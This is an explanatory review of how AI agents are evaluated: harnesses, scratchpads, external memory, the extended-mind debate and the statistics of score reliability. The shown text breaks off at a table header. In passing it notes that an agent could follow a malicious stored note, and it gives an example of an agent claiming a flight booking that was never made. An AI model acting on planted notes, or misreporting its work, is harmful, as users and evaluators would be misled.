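# Evaluating AI agents together with the external tools and memory they use

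## The parts of an AI agent and how it is tested

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a program, completing a form on a website or finding a fact in a patient's records. The model only takes in and produces text, so other software has to run the programs, open the files and return the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a system that perceives an environment, keeps track of a task, decides, acts and adjusts to feedback. The survey also describes how an agent is built, as a model coupled to a harness, which is the software around the model.

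The model is the trained network alone. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout a test, as does its reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text the model generates before it answers. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It selects the text the model receives, runs the tools, keeps the history and ends the run. An agent is one model in one harness, together with the tools and stores it can use. Changing the harness creates a different agent, even with the same model, so testers need to state each score's object of measurement, which is whatever the score is supposed to describe (the model, the harness or the whole agent).

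### One bug, from prompt to final message

Suppose a website's login function accepts an empty password. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses this kind of bug as a sample task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex would approach such a task.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt. In Codex, this contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on what the agent may read and change, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the working folder and, at the end, the request to fix the login. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are short pieces of text coded as whole numbers. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account in one call, including the tokens of its reply.

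The model's reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. A tool is a function that the harness runs when the model calls it. The prompt gives the tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes. The basic tool in Codex is a shell, which runs commands on the machine. For the login bug, the first reply might call the shell to print the file that checks passwords. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next reply may request an edit, and the one after that may request a run of the project's tests. Search works the same way. The model supplies a query, and the tool returns text from the repository, an encyclopedia or the web. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

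Each prompt repeats the earlier ones, so the text grows at every step, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. To keep the agent working, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter substitute once the token count passes a threshold. In an early version of Codex, the substitute was a summary in ordinary language. It now includes an encrypted item, so a tester who reads the log cannot check which facts about the bug were kept.

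Anthropic's developer documentation lists another way to save room, tool-result clearing, which drops old outputs that the agent can fetch again and keeps the record that the call took place. A more drastic measure is a full reset, in which the agent starts with an empty context and a handoff note. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on long-running applications that compaction alone was not enough to get Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its 2025 models, through long tasks, and that resets became essential. The drawback of a reset is that the agent then depends on what the note contains.

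Agents also deliberately keep notes in a scratchpad, which is text that the model writes for later use within one task. A note might record that the empty string gets past the length check. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term with school arithmetic. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and finally the answer, 86. A model of the usual design does a fixed amount of computation before each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation for a harder sum and gives it a place to store the carry. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the scratchpad from chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in running text towards an answer, because a scratchpad stores results for later steps to reuse. In practice the two overlap, because the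 model can reuse any text that is still in its context.

External memory is a store outside the context window that the agent writes to and reads from, within one session or between sessions. It may be a database or a plain file in the repository. If the agent records in a file today that the tests need a running database, it can use that fact next week, provided that something loads the file back into the context. A plan that the agent saves to a file and reopens ten steps later is both a scratchpad and external memory. For test design, whether the file is still there when the next task begins matters more than which term applies. A tester who wants the tasks to be independent has to delete the file between them.

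Cognitive offloading is the use of an action or an object outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. By extension, the term also covers a model's use of external aids. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) takes the example of a shopping list from the psychologist Donald Norman. The list turns a hard problem of recall into an easy one of recognition, without improving the shopper's memory.

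### The harness as three procedures

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a controlled comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines the loop formally. A harness $h$ consists of three procedures, $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$. The state $s_t$ contains everything on record after $t$ steps: the history, the files, the plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. For a model $m$ and a task $x$, the harness repeats three steps while $T_h(s_t) = 0$.

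First, $C_h$ builds the context shown to the model from the state, as $c_t = C_h(s_t)$. The model then draws a reply $a_t$ at random from $\pi_m$, its probability distribution over replies to that context. Next, $U_h$ executes the reply, collects the observation $o_t$ (such as the printed password file), and updates the state from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. $T_h$ determines when to stop. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$, and a grader scores the finished sequence of steps from 0 to 1.

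The loop calls the model at one step, and the model's reply depends only on $c_t$. If a line of the password file is in the state but $C_h$ leaves it out of the context, that line cannot affect the fix. When a repair goes wrong late in a long run, the model may have reasoned badly from a sufficient context, or the context may have lacked a line it needed. The score is the same in both cases, so a tester can tell them apart only with a record of what the model received at each step.

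Compaction is hard to classify under the definition because a model usually writes the summary. Wang and colleagues assign compaction to $U_h$ and count the extra model calls against the run's budget. A poor summary is therefore attributed to the harness even when the agent's own model wrote it, and changing the model also changes how well the harness summarises. This is one way the harness and the model can interact. In their results, the harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

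A file of notes belongs to the state, so it is part of neither $m$ nor $h$, whether or not one accepts the philosophical argument that an external store can be part of a mind. The same model and harness can start the login task with an empty notes file or with notes from fifty earlier repairs in the same repository, and the scores may well differ. A report that names the model and the harness therefore also has to state what the memory contained at the start.

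### Grading, runs and reruns

Once the agent stops, a grader scores the attempt. For the login bug, the grader can be a set of automatic tests, one checking that an empty password is rejected and others that ordinary logins still work. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with their graders. SWE-bench Verified, which draws on problems that users reported in popular Python projects, accepts a fix only if the failing tests now pass and no other tests break. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. The guide also distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades.

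A grader can mark a correct answer wrong. Nye and colleagues asked a model to trace small Python programs on a scratchpad and give the final value under the name "output", but the model used the program's own variable name. Under strict scoring, its accuracy was roughly zero. When the experimenters accepted the other name, accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 11% without a scratchpad. Only the scoring rule had changed, but a tester who relied on strict scoring would have concluded that the scratchpad hurt performance.

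A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and Wang and colleagues call it an "episode". A rerun repeats the attempt with nothing changed, but the result can differ because the model's replies are sampled at random and one different command early on can lead to a different repair. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of fixing the login at least once in three runs, but only a 42% chance of fixing it all three times. The 98% figure is more relevant to a programmer who can review several proposed fixes and keep one, and the 42% figure to a company whose customers each get a single attempt.

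Testers also need reruns to interpret an ablation, which is the same test with one component removed. Suppose an agent loses four points when the tester removes its notes file. If reruns of the complete agent differ by five points, the ablation has not shown that the notes affect the score. Wang and colleagues ran all 107 of their tasks three times for each of 25 combinations of model and harness, 8,025 runs in total. A low score may also reflect weak elicitation, meaning that the tester did not do enough to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools and harness.

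### History of the external aids

Models gained these aids within a few years, starting with the scratchpad in 2021. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models without written steps failed completely, while those with them improved steadily with size. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) then combined reasoning with action in *ReAct*, where a model alternated between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. Their search tool was deliberately crude and mostly returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page. Compared with reasoning alone, the model with this tool did better at checking claims (60.9% against 56.3% on the benchmark FEVER) and slightly worse at questions that draw on several articles (27.4% against 29.4% on HotpotQA). *ReAct* also reported large gains in a text game about household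 chores, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success in that game to prompt examples that closely resemble the test problem, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. Before *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), several groups had trained models to use a search engine or a calculator, either with large amounts of human annotation or for particular tasks. *Toolformer* needed only a handful of examples per tool to train a general model to decide when to call a calculator, a calendar or a search engine. In the same year, according to Zhou and colleagues, the projects Auto-GPT and BabyAGI put a model in a loop with a task list, persistent memory and web access. Coding agents with files, a shell and tests came next, and by January 2026 Codex compacted its own history automatically.

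### What a higher score might mean

*Toolformer* reports an early and unusually clean attempt to separate a model's own ability from the help its tools provide. Schick and colleagues let a model propose tool calls in ordinary text, executed the calls, and kept those for which $L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$. Here $L^+$ is the model's error in predicting the following words when it has the call and its result, $L^-$ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and $\tau$ is a set margin. They then trained the model on the text with the kept calls inserted. On ASDiv, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, the original model scored 7.5%. A copy trained further on the same text without calls scored 9.6%. The tool-trained model scored 40.4% with tool calls enabled and 14.8% with them disabled.

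The comparison with the calls blocked suggests that the calculator added about 26 of the 33 points between 7.5 and 40.4. The rest came from training, perhaps because the model had read so many worked calculations. The 26-point gain also depended on the model's ability to use the calculator. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with smaller models, the smallest gained almost nothing from most of the tools, and a clear benefit appeared only at around 775 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

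Zhou and colleagues instead emphasize that when a coding agent works in a large repository, stored project notes and fixed tool formats change the task the model faces but leave the model itself unchanged. Their review argues for this view but does not measure how much of any gain it explains. For the login bug, both accounts are plausible. An agent with a notes file may succeed more often because the model could already make the repair but lacked room to keep track of it, because the model is good at choosing what to write down, or because an earlier session left the answer in the file. A higher score with the notes file does not by itself show which explanation is correct.

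## Whether an external store is part of the agent

When a coding agent keeps a notes file, a tester has to decide whether the file is part of the agent or part of its surroundings. If it is part of the agent, deleting it between tasks means testing a damaged agent. Otherwise, keeping it gives the agent outside help. Philosophers have argued about the same question for people since *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) proposed that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Several recent papers apply this proposal, known as the extended mind thesis, to the memory stores of AI agents.

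### Otto's notebook

The argument has two parts, one about mental processing and one about beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the part about beliefs more contentious.

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument about processing with the computer game Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. They cite estimates by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind and about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. If an implant in the player's brain did the turning, most people would count that as thinking, and the button differs from the implant mainly in its location. The general rule, known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it does something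 we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

The part about beliefs compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. The argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was available to guide her.
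2. What makes information a belief of this kind is the role it plays in guiding action, whether it is inside the head or outside.
3. The notebook entry plays that role for Otto.
4. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the belief was partly in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They argue that this adds an unnecessary step to every explanation of what he does, just as it would to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, whose notebook lists the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook explains why he and Otto act differently.

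Clark and Chalmers list four features that make a convincing case for treating Otto's notebook as part of his mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can access the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he reads. The information is also there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They consider this last condition arguable, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception. The conditions can be met to different degrees. A Filofax that its owner often ignores is a weaker case than the notebook, and a guidebook that someone opens once is weaker still.

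Otto's access to his notebook is imperfect, since he showers without it and somebody could steal it, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps or drinks too much. The speed of access makes no difference in principle either. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They see no reason to deny that Lucy believes the address, as long as she can retrieve it.

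### Objections and replies

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that close interaction with a thinker does not make an object's own processes cognitive. On this view, constant use and easy access describe only how Otto and his notebook interact, so they do not support the inference that the notebook is part of his mind. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2012) adds that philosophers widely recognise the simplest form of this inference as a fallacy but underestimate how often it appears in the literature.

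A defender can reply that the argument about Otto relies on the entry's role as well as the interaction. The defender need not claim that the notebook itself believes anything, just as nobody claims that a single neuron does. The dispute is then about step 2 and whether playing the right role is enough. According to Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa demand a "mark of the mental", a criterion for what makes a process mental. A common candidate is that brain states have meaning in themselves, while ink has only the meaning that readers give it. This criterion is hard to apply to an AI agent because it is disputed whether a language model's internal states have meaning in themselves. If they do not, neither the model nor its notes file meets the criterion.

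The philosopher Robert Rupert holds the embedded view, which accepts that people depend heavily on tools but places the thinking itself inside the organism. He also disputes step 3, arguing that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack. For example, people who have just learned one set of word pairs find it harder to learn an overlapping set, and nothing similar happens with a notebook.

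Whether the extended or the embedded description is better seems to depend on what one wants to explain. The extended description is shorter and predicts equally well where Otto will walk. But if he ends up on the wrong street, the explanation has to treat the notebook separately, because either the notebook had the wrong address or Otto misread the right one. A tester looking at a failed repair of the login bug also has to separate the note from the model, since the note may have been wrong or the model may have misused a correct one.

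Kourken Michaelian objects to the conditions themselves. He cites research on forgetting and on how people monitor their own memory, which suggests that people do not automatically endorse whatever comes to mind. If ordinary memory fails the conditions, they cannot be what makes something memory. Michaelian concludes that external memory performs a different function from biological memory and is not memory at all. Relaxing the conditions to include ordinary memory would make it harder to explain why a library or the web should be excluded.

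John Sutton, a philosopher of memory, defends the extended mind without requiring external aids to resemble the brain. On his view, they complement the brain and are often useful because they work differently. Writing, for instance, doesn't change over time as human memories do. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that a child's brain develops in ways that complement language and other tools, and Norman's *The Power of Representation* describes tools of thought as complements to human abilities. If this is right, the differences Rupert identifies between notebooks and memory no longer count against the thesis. However, the parity principle then gives less guidance about which objects count as part of the mind. The argument has to rest more on how closely the person and the object interact, and Adams and Aizawa reject that kind of evidence.

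### Norman's checklist and Hutchins's cockpit

In 1991 Norman distinguished between an outside observer's view of an aid and its user's view, a distinction that applies whether or not the aid counts as part of the agent. To an observer, a pilot and a checklist together miss fewer steps than the pilot alone, so the list seems to improve memory. To the pilot, the list changes the task. The pilot no longer has to recall the steps, but has to remember to consult the list, read it and interpret each entry. Someone also has to write the list beforehand.

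The two views call for different measurements. A tester can measure what a notes file does for a coding agent as a whole by comparing scores with and without the file. This comparison does not show how well the model handles the tasks the file creates: writing a useful note, opening the file at the right time and applying the note to the current bug. A model that wrote excellent notes but never reread them would get the same score as if the notes were useless.

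In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins takes the outside view further by studying the cockpit as a single cognitive system. As an airliner slows to land, the crew must extend its flaps and slats, movable parts of the wing that provide enough lift at low speed. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the crew looks up these speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have relatively little else to do. The pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a gauge and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. For 122,000 pounds, the card lists a minimum of 227 knots with flaps and slats retracted, 177 knots with the slats extended, and a landing speed of 128 knots with full flaps.

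Both pilots then slide small pointers, called speed bugs, to the chosen speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. During the descent, the pilot flying watches the needle approach a bug and calls for the next flap setting, and the other pilot moves the handle. On final approach, the pilots check their bugs against the card and against each other's dials. With the bugs in place, the pilots can judge their speed by how close the needle is to a bug, without recalling a number and comparing it with a reading.

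The pilots also found a use for one pointer that its designers had not planned. This pointer marks the target speed and is about ten knots wide at its base. If the needle points to any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target, so a pilot can check the deviation without doing arithmetic.

Hutchins concludes that the speed bugs leave the pilots' own memories unchanged. He says the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, so calling the bugs a memory aid credits a pilot with a property of the whole system. His account draws on airline manuals and more than 100 flights he observed from the cockpit. It explains how people and instruments can share the work of remembering, but it does not measure how much each instrument contributes, because he did not compare crews with and without the bugs. It also does not refute Adams and Aizawa. They distinguish an extended cognitive system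 from extended cognition, so they could accept that the cockpit as a whole does cognitive work while denying that a printed card does any.

Hutchins's method is more useful for evaluating agents than a verdict on whether the store is part of the agent. He first describes the procedure, then how information moves outside the pilots' heads, and finally what each pilot still has to do mentally. Reading a speed from the card, for example, still takes working memory, and pilots sometimes swap two digits. A tester can trace an agent in a similar way, following a fact about the login bug from a test's output into a note, from the note into the context, and from the context into an edit. The fact can get lost or distorted at any of these points.

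### Three stores tested against the conditions

The conditions on Otto's notebook give different results for three kinds of store that a coding agent might use.

| Condition | Notes file loaded at every step | Database seldom queried | Live web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly consulted | Yes, because the harness loads it | No | No, only on request |
| Easily accessible | Yes | Perhaps, if a query finds the entry | Varies with the query and the site |
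| Automatically endorsed | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes, if the agent checked and wrote the notes | Yes, if the agent checked and wrote the entries | No |

The notes file comes closest to Otto's notebook, but Otto habitually consults his notebook, whereas the harness loads the file for the model. If the agent is the model alone, it has no such habit and only receives the text, but if the agent includes the harness, it loads the file itself. The conditions therefore give a clear answer only after somebody has decided what the agent is, which is part of what they were supposed to settle.

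The past-endorsement condition also needs some adapting, since it is unclear what conscious endorsement would mean for a model. The nearest practical substitute is to require that the agent checked the information before writing it down. A note the agent wrote after the tests passed would qualify, but a developer's instruction file would not, even if the harness loads it just as reliably.

The agent often acts without checking the database, like the owner of the Filofax. It may investigate the login bug from the beginning even when the database already contains the cause.

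Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people. But if the agent finds a solution on a web page, checks it and copies it into its notes file, at the next step the solution meets the same conditions as any other note. If a tester blocks search for the next task but leaves the file in place, the agent can still use that solution.

Meeting the conditions is also not always desirable, because an agent that automatically endorsed every note would follow an outdated or malicious one. A tester can measure automatic endorsement with a test based on Twin Otto. The tester changes one line of the notes, such as the name of the file that checks passwords, and counts how often the agent acts on the altered line without verifying it. The tester can also use the logs to measure constancy, as the share of relevant actions that the agent took after reading the store.

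### Access speed as the boundary

Recent papers differ in how much of the extended mind thesis they adopt. Zhou and colleagues take from it the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, but explicitly leave aside its stronger claims about what a mind is.

Feng and Liu (2025), in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, make a more ambitious proposal, although it concerns people's memory rather than an agent's. They propose that once an AI system has access to a person's data, the person no longer has to record something deliberately for it to count as external memory. It is enough that the system can construct the person's beliefs and other attitudes from the data. To support this, they compiled a dataset that includes five years of continuous audio recordings, and they report that AI systems can reconstruct such attitudes from it.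 That would show that the recordings contain information about the person, but not that they count as the person's memory, which depends on how memory is defined.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, make the most specific proposal, which is that access speed marks the boundary. They interpret constant and easy access as a limit on delay. A store that runs inside the agent's own program answers in about 100 microseconds, while a cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds. Suppose that memory may take up at most a fraction $\beta$ of the total time, that one reasoning step takes time $r$, and that one lookup takes time $c$. The number of lookups the agent can afford per step is then

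$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{r}{c}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reasoning step of one second, the agent has time for about 953 lookups per step in the fast store but only 0.36 in the cloud database. Both figures include the time for embedding, which converts text into numbers that the search can compare. Embedding runs locally in the fast setup and over the network in the slow one. The proposal classifies a slow store as an external tool. A store is eligible to be the agent's working memory if a lookup takes little time compared with a reasoning step, and it becomes working memory once the harness queries it.

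This boundary moves when the model changes. If a higher reasoning-effort setting lengthened each step from one second to ten, the agent could make 3.6 lookups per step in the cloud database, and the database would become eligible to count as part of the agent. Khan and Lipizzi accept this kind of consequence and say that a 110-millisecond store could be working memory for a slow enough thinker. But it is inconvenient for a tester if a model setting changes what belongs to the agent.

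Lucy's case raises a further difficulty, because she had the belief even though her connection was slow. Khan and Lipizzi classify Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, as extended long-term memory, and use speed only to decide what counts as working memory. This is consistent with Lucy's case, but by the same reasoning a slow database could be part of an agent's long-term memory, so slowness alone is not enough to exclude it from the agent.

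Their main experiment does show that the store's speed can affect results. Two models each sorted through 24 security alerts in four turns, and 12 were reworded duplicates. The models could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, the harness could check the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident, but all the checks in a turn had to fit into 100 milliseconds. With the fast store, neither model repeated any investigation. With a delay of 110 milliseconds per lookup, no check could finish in time, and both models repeated investigations for 7.2 of the 12 duplicates on average.

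The store returned the same answers at every speed, so the repeated work came entirely from checks that the harness skipped. The result therefore depends on the time limit. When Khan and Lipizzi raised the limit to 500 milliseconds for the smaller model, the average fell to 1.6 repeated investigations even with the slow store. They also tried a common design in which the harness copies the store's contents into the context once, at the start of each turn. The models then repeated only 0.6 and 0.4 investigations on average, about as few as with the fast store, which they could consult at every step. The difference could easily be due to chance. Once-per-turn retrieval misses duplicates that arise within a turn, which might matter more when turns are longer.

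Another of their experiments shows that speed is not sufficient. Four models planned a trip over six turns and then had to list five requirements that were no longer in view. Without an aid, they recalled none. With a fast store and tools for saving and recalling, the models' averages ranged from 3.6 to 4.8. The store had kept every entry, but the agents had often saved the same requirement several times in different words. They read the store only once and received at most eight entries, so duplicates displaced other requirements. When the harness silently blocked near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. Models instructed to restate every requirement in each reply recalled all five in every run. In a 25-turn version, restating still worked perfectly but cost more than the store for every model.

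The missed requirements in Khan and Lipizzi's data seem to reflect a failure of constancy, although Khan and Lipizzi attribute them to a failure of automatic endorsement. The agents accepted what they retrieved, since every requirement returned by the single read also appeared in the final answer. But they consulted the store too rarely and received too little of it when they did. In Norman's terms, the store was reliable, but the agents did poorly at the new tasks of writing to it and consulting it.

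Khan and Lipizzi concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed can show that a store is part of a cognitive process. They claim only that if a context window counts as working memory because of the job it does, then a store that does the same job within the same step should count too. As they acknowledge, their experiments do not test this claim, and their measurements do not depend on it. They also discuss Mainen's Library Theorem, in which the deciding factor is a store's organisation rather than its speed. Khan develops the store used in the tests, so an independent replication of the comparison would be valuable.

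### What an evaluation has to state

Clark and Chalmers argue that their thesis is more than a choice of words because it changes how scientists investigate thinking. The cockpit study partly supports them, because looking only at the pilots would have missed much of how the crew handles the speeds. But an investigator can study the larger system without deciding whether its instruments are part of a mind, as Zhou and colleagues do for agents.

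Suppose one tester thinks the login agent's notes file is part of the agent and another thinks it is a tool. They can run the same tests with and without the file, and each can expect the same scores as the other. They will disagree about whether the agent without its file is damaged or merely unaided, but no score can settle that. An evaluation can therefore leave the metaphysical question open, as long as it states its boundary, meaning what the tester counted as part of the system under test.

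The word "agent" is not precise enough to settle whether an external store is part of one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes managing the state among the harness's functions, while Wang and colleagues treat the state, including the files, as separate from both the model and the harness. Two reports that each apply one of these definitions correctly could therefore treat the same notes file differently.

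Whether to count an external store as part of the agent depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants to know how well its coding agent will perform with its accumulated notes should test the agent with those notes and let it update them as it would in use. A researcher who claims that a new model is better at repairing programs should give the old and new models the same harness and the same initial notes, or none. A test of a claim about the memory system has to change the store while keeping the model and the rest of the harness fixed. How much of the score to attribute to each part is then a statistical question.

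In each case, the tester should report what the memory contained at the start, which stores the agent could read or write, and what was deleted between tasks. Readers can then tell whether a high score came from an agent with experience of a repository or one that started without notes about it.

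## What a score measures: the model, the harness or the pair

Suppose an agent repairs 60% of the bugs in a benchmark. Its developers may cite the score as evidence that their model is better than a competitor's. A company may cite it as a reason to install the agent, and an engineer may cite it as evidence that the agent's notes file helps. The score can be good evidence for one of these claims and very weak evidence for another.

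*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues that comparing two leaderboard scores means comparing two systems, even when the entries name only the models. It adds that developers may have trained a model on particular conventions for calling tools, so a harness can suit one model better than another.

### How a ranking can reverse

In an invented example, two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses, with enough reruns that chance no longer matters. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

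| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 58 | 52 | 55 |
| Average | 54 | 56 | 55 |

A tester who uses only harness 1 will report that model B leads by 8 points, while one who uses only harness 2 will report that model A leads by 8. Each tester ran both models under the same conditions, so neither made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

Wang and colleagues give definitions that separate the parts of such a table. The main effect of a model, $\alpha_m$, is its average across harnesses minus the overall average $\mu$. Here it is zero for both models. The main effect of a harness, $\beta_h$, is its average across models minus the overall average, which gives −1 for harness 1 and +1 for harness 2. The interaction is whatever the main effects leave unexplained in a pair's average score $\bar{y}_{mh}$:

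$$\gamma_{mh} = \bar{y}_{mh} - (\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h).$$

For model A in harness 1, the interaction is 50 − (55 + 0 − 1) = −4. It is +4 for model A in harness 2, +4 for model B in harness 1 and −4 for model B in harness 2. Almost all the variation in the table comes from the interaction.

A company choosing among these four agents should take model A in harness 2, which has the highest score. A researcher can't say which model is better in general, because each scores higher in one harness and their averages are equal. Suppose harness 2 is harness 1 with a notes file added. The file raises model A's score by 10 points and lowers model B's by 6, so the average gain of 2 points doesn't describe its effect on either model.

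An interaction does not always reverse a ranking. If model B had scored 40 and 42, the second harness would still have helped model A more, but model A would have led in both harnesses. The size of an interaction also depends on which models are compared. When *Harness-Bench* (2026) dropped one model from its analysis, the interaction for a different model in the harness Goose fell from 4.62 to 1.92 points.

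*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a real case that resembles the invented one. Four models each handled 156 cases under banking conduct rules in each of five harnesses. The harnesses' averages across the models were close, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1% correct. But qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models, with 93.6%, in a harness that added a reviewer, and last, with 82.1%, in one where it could reach the policy only through search. The evidence for an interaction between model and harness across all 20 combinations was weaker. If there were no interaction, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time.

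### How reliable a ranking is

Generalizability theory can be used to calculate how well a score supports each kind of claim. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. It suits cases such as an essay exam, where a candidate's mark depends partly on which examiner read the essay. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, with models as the candidates and harnesses as the examiners.

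The tester first chooses the object of measurement, then lists the conditions that could vary, such as the tasks and the harness. The object's universe score is the average it would get across all the conditions the claim is meant to cover. Reliability is the variance of the universe scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors that can change the ranking. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores.

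For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with M for model, H for harness and T for task, the formula is

$$E\rho^2_M = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MH}}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T\,n_H}}.$$

- $E\rho^2_M$ is the reliability of the model ranking.
- $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance among the models' universe scores.
- $\sigma^2_{MT}$ is the model-by-task interaction, which is large when different models solve different tasks.
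- $\sigma^2_{MH}$ is the model-by-harness interaction, as in the invented table.
- $\sigma^2_e$ is the residual, which combines the chance variation of a single run with any special fit between one model, one harness and one task.
- $n_T$ and $n_H$ are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Each model attempts every task in every harness.

Because each run either passes or fails, Hardy and colleagues estimate the variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding one unit raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. On this scale, the residual variance is fixed at $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

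Suppose that the model variance is 1, the model-by-harness interaction is 0.5 and the model-by-task interaction is 1. With 100 tasks in one harness, the denominator is 1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033 = 1.543, and the reliability is 1/1.543, or about 0.65. Adding more tasks shrinks only the 0.01 and 0.033 terms, which total 0.043, and leaves the 0.5 from the model-by-harness interaction unchanged.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
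|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.87 |

Spreading the same 100 runs over four harnesses therefore improves the ranking far more than adding any number of tasks, although the table does not include the work of setting up three more harnesses.

The formula leaves out the main effect of the harness because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking. This effect can be left out only when all the models run in the same harnesses. On a leaderboard where each developer submits a model in its own harness, a good harness can make a mediocre model rank above a better one.

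When the object of measurement is the agent, differences between harnesses become part of the signal:

$$E\rho^2_{MH} = \frac{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_H + \sigma^2_{MH}}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_H + \sigma^2_{MH} + (\sigma^2_{MT} + \sigma^2_{HT} + \sigma^2_e)/n_T}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_H$ is the variance of the harness main effect and $\sigma^2_{HT}$ is the variance of the harness-by-task interaction. If $\sigma^2_H = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2_{HT} = 1$, then 100 tasks rank the agents with a reliability of 2/2.053, or about 0.97. The benchmark is therefore excellent for choosing an agent but mediocre for ranking the models inside the agents.

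Claims about the level of a score, such as that a model passes or falls short of a fixed threshold, are even harder to support. An easy set of tasks or a strong harness can change the conclusion even if it raises every model's score equally, so task difficulty and the harness main effect count as error too. With a task-difficulty variance of 4, reliability falls from 0.65 for a model ranking to 0.48 for the models' score levels. Hardy and colleagues find that the reliability of score levels is lower than that of rankings on all nine benchmarks they study in detail, and close to zero on several.

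### Reliability on nine benchmarks

The main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Princeton University's public collection of agent results. They contain 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 harnesses, on 1,117 tasks. Hardy and colleagues count the same network at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. Their Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values for each reliability, and the table lists the medians.

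| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Harnesses | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
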